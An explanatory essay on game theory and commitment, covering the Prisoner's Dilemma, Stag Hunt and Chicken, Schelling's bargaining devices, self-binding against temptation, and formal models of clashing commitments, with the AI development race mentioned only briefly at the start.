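# Commitment in game theory and why groups lock themselves into harmful courses, with the race to build advanced AI as a case

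## What it means for a group to harm itself

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Social scientists use it to explain how all the members of a group can end up worse off even though none of them acted foolishly. For example, herdsmen overgraze a pasture they share, two firms cut prices until neither earns much, and rival states build weapons that both would rather do without. Some observers describe the race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same terms.

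Many of these explanations involve commitment. A player makes a commitment when it restricts its own later choices in a way that is hard to undo and visible to others. Commitment can make a promise believable, but it can also hold a group to a ruinous course.

### Three games

In game theory, a game is a model with three parts, which Osborne (2004) lists in the introductory textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium*: a set of players (people, firms, states), a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the combinations of actions that could result. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome. Often only the order of the numbers matters, so payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 100, 0 and −2. Their sizes matter once players weigh risks. A strategy is a player's complete plan of action. When everyone moves once and at the same time,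 a strategy is just an action.

A Nash equilibrium, which owes its name to the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. In symbols, the set of choices a* is an equilibrium if

uᵢ(a*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every action aᵢ open to that player. Here uᵢ is player i's payoff, and a*₋ᵢ stands for what everybody else does in a*. Osborne compares an equilibrium to a stable social norm, one that nobody wants to break while the others keep to it.

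Stable norms can be terrible, so we need a separate way to judge outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-worse (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) when another available outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. This test is cautious because it never weighs one person's gain against another's loss, so a group that ends up with a Pareto-worse outcome has harmed itself by any reasonable standard.

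In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay quiet, each serves one year for a minor offence. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves four years. If both inform, each serves three. Osborne gives these outcomes payoffs from 3 (freedom) down to 0 (four years). Each entry in the table lists the row player's payoff first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Stay quiet | Inform |
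|---|---|---|
| **Stay quiet** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Inform** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A cell is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching alone. At (2, 2), either suspect can move from 2 to 3 by informing. In the cells where only one suspect informs, the quiet one can move from 0 to 1 by informing too. At (1, 1), neither gains by switching, because a suspect who goes silent alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual informing is therefore the only equilibrium, and it is also the only cell that is Pareto-worse than another. Neither suspect has to guess what the other will do, since informing (or "defecting", in the usual jargon) gives a higher payoff either way.

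The Stag Hunt is a game based on a remark by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can run off and catch a hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) assigns a payoff of 4 to a share of the deer, 3 to a hare, and 0 to waiting for the deer alone.

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
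| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both (4, 4) and (3, 3) are equilibria here. A hunter whose partner waits for the stag loses 1 by leaving, and a hunter whose partner chases hares loses 3 by waiting alone. Both hunters prefer (4, 4), but reaching it takes trust. If a hunter believes the partner will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is the better bet only when p is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the chance is one half will hunt hare. Trust is much harder to reach in larger groups. If a hunt needs all ten of its hunters, one who is 90% sure of each of the other nine has only a 39% chance of seeing them all take part, and would need to be about 97% sure of each for stag to be the better bet.

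In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash.

| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Its equilibria include the two lopsided cells, where one driver swerves and the other goes straight. From (6, 6) either driver gains by going straight, and from (0, 0) either gains by swerving. The crash is the only Pareto-worse cell and is not an equilibrium, so it is puzzling that sensible drivers could ever end up there. One answer is that they fail to settle who will yield. In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses at random, going straight one time in three. Against such an opponent, swerving and going straight both earn 14/3 on average (about 4.7), so neither driver can do better by changing strategy. They crash one time in nine, and each averages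 less than the 6 they would get if both swerved. They can also crash because each has committed to going straight before seeing the other do so.

A small change in payoffs can turn one of these games into another. Skyrms (2007) starts with a Stag Hunt in which a lone defector gets 2 and mutual cooperators get 3, then turns it into a Prisoner's Dilemma just by raising the lone defector's payoff to 4. An arms race can be either game. Osborne points out that it is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each country most wants to be the only one with bombs, and a Stag Hunt if bombs are so costly that each would rather have none as long as the other has none. With both sides building, the two races would look the same from outside, but the Stag Hunt would be far easier to stop.

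Real people don't always defect, even when the payoff table makes defecting their best choice. Osborne reports experiments in which students played the Prisoner's Dilemma a few times for low stakes, against changing opponents. Between 50 and 94% of them defected, depending on the payoffs and the design. In a later experiment the figure was 78% over the last ten of twenty rounds. Where the players could talk face to face, the defection rate fell to between 29 and 70%. Osborne calls this evidence inconclusive, because a student who cooperates may be inexperienced or may care about the other player's money, in which case the real payoffs are not the ones in the table. That seems right, and it limits what the games can do, since they give the consequences of a set of preferences but can't establish which preferences people have.

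### A threat that is not credible

In all three tables, the players move at once. A new difficulty appears when they take turns. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) gives the example of a challenger deciding whether to enter a market that an incumbent firm controls. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can acquiesce, which gives the challenger 2 and the incumbent 1, or fight, which leaves both with 0.

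The incumbent wants to threaten to fight if the challenger enters. If the challenger believes the threat and stays out, neither firm gains by changing its plan alone, so the challenger's plan to stay out and the incumbent's plan to fight entry form a Nash equilibrium. A threat or promise is credible if, when the time comes, its maker would have reason to carry it out or no choice but to do so. The incumbent's threat, on which this equilibrium depends, is not credible, because once the challenger has entered, the incumbent earns 0 by fighting and 1 by acquiescing.

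Backward induction identifies such bluffs. The analyst works out what the player at the last decision would do, then moves to the decision before it, taking that answer as given. Here the incumbent would acquiesce, so the challenger enters, because entering yields 2 and staying out yields 1. Game theorists call the result a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' after every possible sequence of moves, including sequences that would not occur if everyone followed their strategies. A strategy must therefore cover every point at which the player might have to move, even points the player never expects to reach.

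If the incumbent could bind itself in advance to fight, the challenger would stay out and the incumbent would get 2 instead of 1. The incumbent gains by having fewer options, and this idea is the basis of the economist Thomas Schelling's account of commitment.

Backward induction is mentally demanding. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that both players know will last exactly a hundred rounds, defection is best in the last round, so it is also best in the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a series, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they did not settle into unconditional defection. Nash, who commented on a draft about the experiment, doubted that anyone could reason backwards through a hundred moves.

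### Harm that nobody chose and harm that the group chose

People say that a group harmed itself in two quite different situations.

Sometimes the outcome is the sum of what the members did separately, and no one chose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard laboratory version, the public goods game, in which players keep their money or put it in a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Suppose ten players have 10 coins each and the pot triples. If all contribute everything, each ends with 30. But a coin in the pot returns only 0.3 of a coin to the person who put it there, so every player does better by holding back, and a lone free rider among nine contributors ends with 37. If all ten follow that reasoning, each ends with only 10 coins, a result that none of them aimed at or agreed on.

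In other cases, a group makes a collective decision that binds it to a course that turns out badly. A board might sign a contract, a union might vote to strike, or a government might ratify a treaty. Here it makes sense to treat the group as one player with one payoff, as the entry game does with the incumbent firm.

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2003) similarly distinguishes collections, such as the pedestrians on a street, from groups that act on a shared purpose. He also shows how far such a group's decisions can differ from its members' views. In his example, three worker-owners must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure effective and the loss bearable.

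| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **B** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **C** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote directly on whether to make the sacrifice, they reject it unanimously. If they vote on each of the three reasons and accept the conclusion that follows, they approve it, and the group adopts a policy that every member thinks is mistaken. Pettit argues that any group that makes judgments over time will eventually face a question that its earlier judgments already settle. It can then stick to those judgments against its members' present wishes, or follow their wishes and contradict itself.

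### Whether the group is irrational

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common view that the Prisoner's Dilemma pits individual rationality against group rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a more careful account. He called a theory about how to act collectively self-defeating if everyone who follows it successfully ends up worse off by the theory's own standard, which can happen even when each person did the best thing available. The blog post *Solving Prisoners Dilemma* (2005) retells an example in which two parents can each either give their own child some benefit or help the other parent give theirs a somewhat larger one. If both follow a morality of putting their own child first, they choose the smaller benefit, and both children get less than if the parents had helped each other.

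Parfit thought that being collectively self-defeating was a serious defect in a morality, since morality is supposed to work for people as a group. It is less clearly a defect in a theory of self-interest, which is meant only to guide each person individually. Some theorists hold that a correct account of morality, or even of rationality, could never be collectively self-defeating. The working paper *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* (2024) uses counterexamples to argue against this view.

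When players reach a bad equilibrium through separate choices, "irrational" is best read as shorthand for "Pareto-worse". The ten players in the public goods game, for example, have no shared mind that could reason badly. A board or a government can be literally irrational, because it holds views and can contradict them. Sceptics about group agents dispute this, replying that members foresee such contradictions and vote strategically. Worker C, for instance, could defeat the pay sacrifice by falsely voting that the danger is slight, and an observer who treated the three workers as a single mind would miss this.

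### Bad luck and bad bets

A group that commits itself to a course and is harmed as a result did not necessarily choose badly. Suppose the incumbent firm's board can sign a contract that forces the firm to fight any entrant. The challenger might not hear of the contract in time, or might enter anyway. Signing earns the firm 2 if the challenger stays out, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is 2p. Not signing earns it 1. On the standard view that a rational player prefers the higher expected payoff, the board should sign if p is above one half.

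With p at 0.9, signing is worth 1.8 and is a good gamble, even if the challenger enters and the board loses. Signing is worth only 0.6 if p is 0.3, which makes it harmful in expectation even if the challenger happens to stay away. One ruinous price war is therefore weak evidence that the contract was a mistake. We should judge the decision by the p that the board had good reason to believe at the time. If we used whatever p the board actually believed, overconfidence would make any foolish decision count as a good gamble.

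Whether a group has harmed itself also depends on whose payoffs are counted. If the numbers are profits in the same currency, the two firms together earn 3 when the challenger stays out, 3 when it enters peacefully, and 0 when they fight. Compared with peaceful entry, a contract that works moves 1 from the challenger to the incumbent, while a contract that fails destroys all 3. So at p = 0.9, the board's contract raises its own firm's expected profit but lowers the two firms' combined expected profit by 0.3.

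### Two kinds of lock-in

Lock-in, the persistence of a harmful course, also takes two forms. In an equilibrium lock-in, everyone is free to leave, but nobody gains by leaving alone. The ecologist Garrett Hardin described the herdsman on a common pasture as "locked into a system that compels him to increase his herd without limit", though no physical barrier or contract keeps him there. In a closed-exit lock-in, someone has made leaving costly or impossible.

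How a group can escape an equilibrium lock-in depends on the game. In a stag hunt, hunters who are all hunting hares need assurance that the others will switch to stag too. Skyrms acknowledges that standard theory explains little about how such beliefs change. In several of the models he surveys, a population that makes occasional random errors spends nearly all its time hunting hares. The outcome is better when hunters can choose their partners, because stag hunters learn to seek each other out and the others may come to imitate them.

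Assurance doesn't help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still gains by defecting. Some critics rightly complain that this makes the dilemma unsolvable as stated. The way out is to change the payoffs. In the table above, any fine on informing greater than 1 makes silence the better choice whatever the other suspect does. Repeating the game can also change the payoffs. Skyrms takes a Prisoner's Dilemma with a 60% chance of another round after each one, and lets players either always defect or cooperate until the other defects, then defect from then on. Two conditional cooperators expect 7.5 each over the whole series. A constant defector who meets one of them expects 7, and two constant defectors expect 5 each. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria. The repeated game is a Stag Hunt, in which a player who trusts the other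 to cooperate does better by cooperating too.

Now suppose the two hunters have each signed a contract to hunt only hares, with a penalty of 2 for going after the stag. Hunting stag together now gives each hunter 4 − 2 = 2, while a hare is still worth 3, so even a hunter who fully trusts the other will hunt hares. Meetings and promises would not change this while the contracts remained in force. Cancelling the contracts would not be enough if the hunters still distrusted each other, since they would fall back into the ordinary Stag Hunt at its worse equilibrium. The contracts may also be hard to cancel, because a penalty the hunters could waive at will would not have bound them in the first place.

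## Commitment: how giving up options can pay

A firm that has bound itself to fight newcomers can earn more than one that stays free to choose, because the newcomers keep away. Commitment can also help a bargainer. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied deals that would benefit both sides but in which better terms for one mean worse terms for the other. Both sides prefer any price within some range to no sale, so each would give way rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. Schelling saw nothing in the logic of the situation that would make them settle on a particular price. He looked for the answer in tactics, in particular a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

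### The house and the bet

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. He gives no figure for the seller, so suppose the seller would accept no less than $15,000. The buyer can announce a firm limit of $16,000, but the seller knows the buyer would pay more if pressed. If the seller holds out for $19,000 and the buyer believes the seller won't go lower, the buyer pays it, because gaining $1,000 is better than gaining nothing.

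Now the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party. The buyer will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house.

| Price | Buyer's gain, no bet | Buyer's gain, with bet | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$16,000** | $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| **$17,000** | $3,000 | −$2,000 | $2,000 |
| **$19,000** | $1,000 | −$4,000 | $4,000 |
| **No sale** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the bet in place, the buyer would rather walk away than pay anything above $16,000. Holding out made sense when the buyer was free to pay more, but now the seller does best to accept $16,000 and gain $1,000. Schelling thought that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, so a buyer who wants the seller to believe in a limit of $16,000 should make it true.

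The forfeit has to be big enough. If it were only $3,000, the buyer would still come out $100 ahead by paying $16,900, and a seller who knew the terms would ask for that price. The buyer would then spend $19,900 including the forfeit, more than most of the prices they might have reached without a bet.

Even the $5,000 bet has a weakness, as Schelling points out. The seller can offer the third party, say, $500 to cancel it. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, and the seller can threaten to sell at that price immediately, so $500 looks attractive. Once the bet is off, the buyer will again pay up to $20,000. If they settle at $18,000, the seller ends up with $17,500 instead of $16,000. The bet only moves the negotiation to another person, who the buyer hopes will be harder to find or less willing to bargain. Betting with many people would help, because the seller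 would have to find them all. Schelling also imagined firms that specialise in holding such contracts and whose business depends on never renegotiating one.

### What a commitment needs

A commitment must therefore be hard for anyone to reverse, not just the person who makes it. The other party must also know about it. A seller who has never heard of the bet will go on asking for $19,000, and the buyer will have to refuse a price they would otherwise have paid.

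The seller has to understand the commitment as well as see it. The seller might read the contract and wrongly conclude that no court would enforce it, or might not follow the reasoning at all. Schelling remarks that a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary who is too unintelligent to understand it. So bargaining can reward what we normally consider a weakness. A man on the porch who says he will stab himself unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

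The commitment must also come before the other side's. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. The first person to swear to a price wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If the seller has already sworn to accept no less than $19,000, a buyer who swears to pay no more than $16,000 gains nothing and makes a sale impossible. The same happens if they swear at the same moment. People can therefore benefit from being known to be unreachable, because a rival's oath cannot stop them from swearing their own. But they have to be unreachable before the rival commits. After that, not having heard the rival's oath only makes them more likely to swear an incompatible one.

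Schelling thought that outside that imaginary culture, there is no simple and universal way to bind oneself. People and governments have many methods, but most are ambiguous or only occasionally available. He concluded that who can commit, and how, is mainly an empirical question about institutions.

### Chicken with one option removed

The effect of a commitment is easiest to see in Chicken. When both drivers are free to steer, the game has three equilibria, which give the row driver 7, 2 or about 4.7, and the payoffs don't determine which one the drivers will play. If the row driver visibly disables the steering, only one row of the table is left.

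| Chicken, row driver committed | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

When the row driver is committed to going straight, the column driver gets 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight, and so swerves. This is the only equilibrium left, and it gives the row driver 7, the best payoff in the game. In Schelling's version, a driver speeds up until stopping is impossible. Only the other driver can then prevent a crash, and is forced to yield if they realise this. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who was last able to prevent an accident.

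Here too, the commitment helps only if the other driver sees it. Suppose the column driver doesn't notice the disabled steering and still goes straight at random one time in three. The row driver then averages 7 × 2/3, or about 4.7, the same as before, but the cars now crash one time in three instead of one in nine.

A fine on swerving can have the same effect as disabling the steering, provided it is greater than 2. With a fine of 1, the row driver would still prefer swerving (2 − 1 = 1) to a crash (0), so the column driver could safely go straight, and the row driver would lose the amount of the fine and gain nothing from it.

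Whether this tactic works depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suspect gains nothing by committing to inform, because the other suspect was going to inform anyway, and a suspect who commits to silence gets the worst sentence. In the Stag Hunt, if one hunter is visibly bound to wait for the stag, the other's best reply is to wait too, and both end up with 4. Commitment helps a player when it changes the other player's best reply in the committed player's favor, and sometimes the change benefits both.

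### Threats and promises

The driver with no steering goes straight whatever the other driver does. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, distinguished this kind of commitment from a threat, which fixes a reaction instead of an action. People who make a threat declare that, if the other side does a certain thing, they will respond in a way they would prefer not to when the time comes. The incumbent firm that promises a price war to any entrant is making a threat. If the firm would profit from the price war, its statement would be what Schelling calls a warning. A warning has to be believed, but it requires no commitment, because the firm would want to carry it out anyway.

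A threat works when the other side avoids triggering it, so the threatener never has to carry it out. This is why, as Schelling observed, the more certain a threatener is to carry out a threat, the less likely it is to be needed. It is also why a threat can work even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. For example, the owner of a new car can threaten to ram an old one, and the threat can work if the other driver believes it.

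A promise commits its maker to do something that the other side wants and that the maker will later be tempted not to do. Suppose one suspect in the Prisoner's Dilemma chooses after seeing what the other has done. Without a promise, both still inform and get 1. Now suppose the second suspect makes a binding promise to stay quiet if the first does, while remaining free to inform if the first informs. The first suspect gets 2 by staying quiet and 1 by informing, so both stay quiet and get 2. Unlike a threat, this promise has to be carried out when it works. The second suspect could get 3 instead of 2 by breaking it, so the penalty for doing so must be greater than 1. An unconditional promise to stay quiet would have failed, because the first suspect could have informed and gotten 3.

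Threats and promises also differ in who should be able to release whoever makes them. A threat would be useless if its target could cancel the commitment behind it, which is why threats so often involve a third party. A promise is owed to the other side, who may enforce or waive it. Schelling notes that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because people are reluctant to lend money to a firm they cannot take to court.

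Some aims require both a threat and a promise. To get spies to reveal themselves, a government has to threaten to hunt them relentlessly and also promise immunity to those who come forward. Without the promise, a spy would expect punishment either way and stay hidden.

### Devices and how they fail

The house buyer's bet is the simplest commitment device. A penalty works as long as it exceeds what the person bound by it would gain by yielding, and nobody can persuade the person who would collect it to waive it. Other devices don't rely on a penalty.

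One way to commit is to send a delegate with fixed orders. In another version of the house story, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot legally meet again for several months, so the agent has no power to pay more. Schelling thought the American executive branch gained a similar advantage in foreign negotiations when Congress had fixed the executive's position by law and would clearly not reconvene in time to change it. This fails if the other side thinks the agent can telephone for new instructions.

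A delegate can also help a principal by wanting different things than the principal does. In Schelling's example, a rival chooses a column and the principal then chooses a row. Each cell below lists the payoffs of the principal, the rival and the delegate, in that order.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

If the principal decides, the principal will answer Left with Top, to get 5 rather than 0, and Right with Bottom, to get 1 rather than 0. The rival expects 3 from Left and 5 from Right, so the rival goes Right and the principal gets 1. Now suppose the principal irrevocably hands the decision to the agent, who prefers Top in both cases. The rival now expects 3 from Left and only 2 from Right, so the rival goes Left. The principal gets 5, and would still have 3 after paying the agent's 2 out of that.

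This example depends on the delegation being irrevocable. If the principal is paying the agent and the rival goes Right anyway, the principal and agent together get 0 under Top and 1 under Bottom. They would do better to cancel the arrangement and share the difference. A rival who expects them to do so will go Right, and the delegation fails for the same reason as the bet.

Bargainers can also stake their reputation. A union that deals with many employers can hold out against one of them, because a visible retreat would weaken it with all the others. An employer with a single plant and a single union has no other future negotiations to protect in this way. The tactic works only if outsiders can compare the opening demand with the final settlement, so secrecy defeats it. Schelling suggests that the other side can also obscure the comparison, for example by offering fringe benefits that nobody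 can convert into an hourly wage.

A reputation can bind players if losing it would lead to a worse relationship and they care enough about the future. This holds even though the past is over when the next bargain starts. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, shows why with a two-round example. The first round is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two friendly players get 30 each, two aggressive players get 20 each, and a player who is aggressive towards a friendly one gets 50 and leaves the other with 0. If the second round were the same game, a promise to reward friendliness would be empty, by backward induction. Myerson makes the second round a Stag Hunt instead, with one equilibrium worth 50 to each player and another worth 20. The players can now credibly agree to play the good equilibrium if both were friendly in the first round, and the bad one otherwise.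 A player who turns aggressive in the first round gains 20 at once and loses 30 later. This deters anyone who values a point in the second round at more than two thirds of a point now.

Governments stake their reputations on commitments too, and Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* describes how opponents get round them. A child whose parents have forbidden it to go in the water sits on the bank with its feet submerged, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single step seems worth a fuss. Rival states do the same with small intrusions they can pass off as accidents. Vague commitments are the easiest to erode. Schelling thought the American commitment to West Berlin was strong because the area had a clear boundary and American troops were in it. He considered the commitment to the city as a whole ambiguous, and when the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments were able to decide that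 they had no obligation to knock it down.

Leaders can also commit themselves by rousing their own public. In Schelling's example, a union wants a wage of $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, its officials persuade the members that the company can afford $2, and even that any negotiator who comes back with much less must be incompetent. Management then faces officials who have deliberately given up their power to prevent a strike. If they accepted $1.60, the members would throw them out or strike anyway.

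This device binds leaders because their own side would punish them for backing down. National governments use it when they make fiery public statements before a conference, and Schelling expected it to work differently for democracies and dictatorships. The other side can respond by insisting on closed talks. The danger is that anger is easier to stir up than to calm. If the company really can't pay $2, the union ends up in a strike that its leaders don't want and can no longer call off.

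Schelling concedes that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is using such a tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident. For example, a union official who gives a furious speech may just be angry. Schelling's essay offers examples but no data, so it shows that the tactic makes sense but not how often people use it on purpose.

The most extreme device is automatic retaliation, which removes the decision. Schelling describes a Norwegian directive of 1949 that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack, whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. He also describes a Swiss order of April 1940 that instructed soldiers to treat any sign of surrender, from any source, as enemy propaganda. Schelling thought the main purpose of these standing orders was discipline and morale, but an invader who knew of them would also have had less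 hope of frightening the government into giving up. A small garrison can have a similar effect. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin were too few to stop the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it nearly impossible for the United States to stay out of the war.

Automatic retaliation works as a commitment because nobody can reconsider it, but for the same reason it can't make allowances for accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation. Schelling judged that the statement made it somewhat more likely that a single nuclear explosion would start a general war, even if Soviet leaders had not fully intended the explosion.

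The other problem is that an opponent may not believe the commitment. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American politician Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and Khrushchev's colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling conceded that this might have intimidated somebody. But he doubted that the American government should rely on such a ritual, and thought the Soviets would always suspect that Americans would reconsider and give them one more chance.

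### Binding oneself against oneself

People also commit themselves when there is no rival. Schelling mentions the dieter who bets on keeping to the diet, and the smoker who takes a holiday somewhere remote without cigarettes. These devices resemble the house buyer's, but they guard against the person's own later temptation rather than influence someone else.

According to the essay *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, the economist Alfred Marshall had already noticed that poor people often bought coal or alcohol in small amounts rather than keep a cheaper bulk supply at home. The same essay credits Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, with the first theoretical account of why people need to limit their own choices in this way. The explanation depends on how people discount rewards, meaning how much less they value a reward because they have to wait for it.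 If each day of waiting reduces the value of every reward by the same percentage, a person's ranking of two future rewards never changes as the rewards get closer. Strotz showed that any other pattern can make a person's preferences inconsistent over time.

For example, suppose someone values a reward of size A that is D days away at A/(1 + D). They can have either 50 on a certain day or 80 the day after. Ten days ahead, the 50 is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the 80 is worth 80/12, or about 6.7, so the person plans to wait for the 80. When the day comes, the 50 is worth 50 and the 80 is worth only 40, so the person takes the 50. Someone who expects this could arrange in advance to forfeit 15 for taking the smaller reward, which would cut its value to 35 and make waiting the better choice on the day. Someone who cannot bind themselves can still choose the best plan among those they will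 actually carry out.

The house buyer has no such inconsistency, since the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer before the bet, during the haggling and afterwards. The buyer's problem is that the seller can take advantage of a flexible opponent, so the bet works only if the seller knows about it. The dieter's wager works even if only the person holding the stakes knows about it. We can distinguish the two kinds of commitment by asking whether they would still be worth making in secret. For example, a government that passes a law to stop itself from overspending before elections benefits even if no foreign power notices. But a government that secretly binds itself to retaliate takes on the risk without deterring anyone.

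### Positions the other side cannot accept

So far the house buyer has known what the seller would accept, but in practice buyers have to guess. Schelling warned that all these tactics risk creating "an immovable position that goes beyond the ability of the other to concede". Both sides would then like to undo the commitment, but they disagree about how, since each way of undoing it leads to a different deal. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, turned Schelling's theory into a formal model. In the model, conceding carries a penalty, and a player's ability to commit depends on the size of the demand. The players either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands, lose time, and then bear the penalty for conceding.

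The house buyer's bet may prevent the buyer from conceding later. Suppose the seller's minimum is $15,000 with a probability of 70% and $17,000 with a probability of 30%, and that without a bet the two would settle at $18,000 either way. The buyer then gains $2,000 by haggling. With the bet, the buyer gains $4,000 if the minimum is $15,000 and nothing if it is $17,000, for an average of $2,800. A buyer who cares only about the average should make the bet. But the seller's average gain falls from $2,400 to $700, so together they lose an average of $900. Three times in ten, the seller turns down $16,000, the buyer cannot offer $17,000, and the house stays unsold, although both would have been better off at any price between $17,000 and $20,000.

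## When both sides commit at the same time

Two commitments can prevent a sale even when the buyer and seller know everything about each other. Schelling returned to his imaginary culture of binding oaths and imagined its people bargaining by mail. An oath binds its author once the letter is signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the buyer swears to pay no more than $16,000, the seller swears to accept no less than $19,000, and their letters cross in the mail, there can be no sale, even though the house is worth $5,000 more to the buyer than to the seller.

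Schelling noted that each party must now consider the chance that the other has already signed, or is about to. Suppose they would settle on $17,500 if neither signed. The table gives the buyer's gain first.

| | Seller doesn't sign | Seller signs for $19,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer doesn't sign** | $2,500, $2,500 | $1,000, $4,000 |
| **Buyer signs for $16,000** | $4,000, $1,000 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. If the buyer thinks the seller will sign with probability p, signing is worth 4,000(1 − p) and not signing is worth 1,000p + 2,500(1 − p), so signing is better when p is below 0.6. In one equilibrium, each signs with probability 0.6. The sale then fails 36% of the time and each party gains $1,600 on average, though both would gain $2,500 if neither could sign.

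One could argue that these two only need a better convention. If each expected the other to commit to $17,500, both could do so and the sale would go through. In 1953 Nash studied a similar game, in which two players name their shares at the same time and receive them if the shares add up to no more than the whole. Any two shares that add up to exactly the whole are an equilibrium. On this view, a clash of commitments is a failure of coordination that sensible parties could learn to avoid. Researchers later used models to examine whether they always could.

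### Commitments that might not hold

The economist Vincent Crawford published the first formal version of Schelling's argument, *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, in 1982. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, describes the model's two stages. Both players first announce a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each player then decides whether to stick to its own or accept the other's offer. Backing down carries a penalty, but the players learn how large it is only after they have made their demands. If the penalty turns out to be large for both, both stick and the deal fails.

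Crawford showed that such failures can be unavoidable. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011), when a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement. A simplified example shows why. Two players divide a pie of size 1. Each ends up bound to its demand with probability q, and otherwise can back down for free. Suppose both are expected to demand half, but one demands everything instead. If it is bound and the other isn't, it gets the whole pie. If both are bound, it gets nothing. If it isn't bound, it accepts half. On average it gets q(1 − q) + (1 − q)/2.

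When q is 0.2, a player who demands everything from a moderate opponent gets 0.56 on average, more than the half it would get by being moderate. When q is 0.8, it gets only 0.26. Moderation breaks down whenever q is below one half, because each player can expect the other to give way. If both demand everything when q is 0.2, they clash only 4% of the time, but no convention can prevent those clashes.

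Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, found that conflict could be far more common. In their model, players choose whether to attempt a commitment, and attempting one slightly lowers a player's payoff. If each attempt succeeds with a probability q below 1, their analysis rules out every outcome except the one in which both players try. Both attempts then succeed, and conflict follows, with probability q².

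In a simplified case with no cost, each player can either try to claim the whole pie or refrain. If only one player's claim holds, that player takes everything. If both claims hold, the pie is destroyed, and if neither does, they split it evenly. Each attempted claim holds with probability q, here set to 0.5. A player who tries while the other refrains gets 1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, which averages 0.75 and leaves the other with an average of 0.25. If both try, four results are equally likely. The first player gets 0 if both claims hold, 1 if only their own does, 0 if only the other's does, and 0.5 if neither does, for an average of 0.375.

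| | Refrain | Try to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| **Try to commit** | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.375, 0.375 |

Each player does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so the choice whether to try is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both would prefer that neither tried, and when both try, together they lose a quarter of the pie on average.

In the postal example, the fear of a clash could hold a party back, because a buyer who gave way to the seller's letter still gained $1,000. Here a player who gives way to a successful claim gets nothing, so the player has nothing to lose by trying to commit. A failed attempt changes nothing. If the player's attempt succeeds and the rival's fails, the player gains half a pie. If both succeed, the pie is destroyed, but the rival would have taken all of it anyway.

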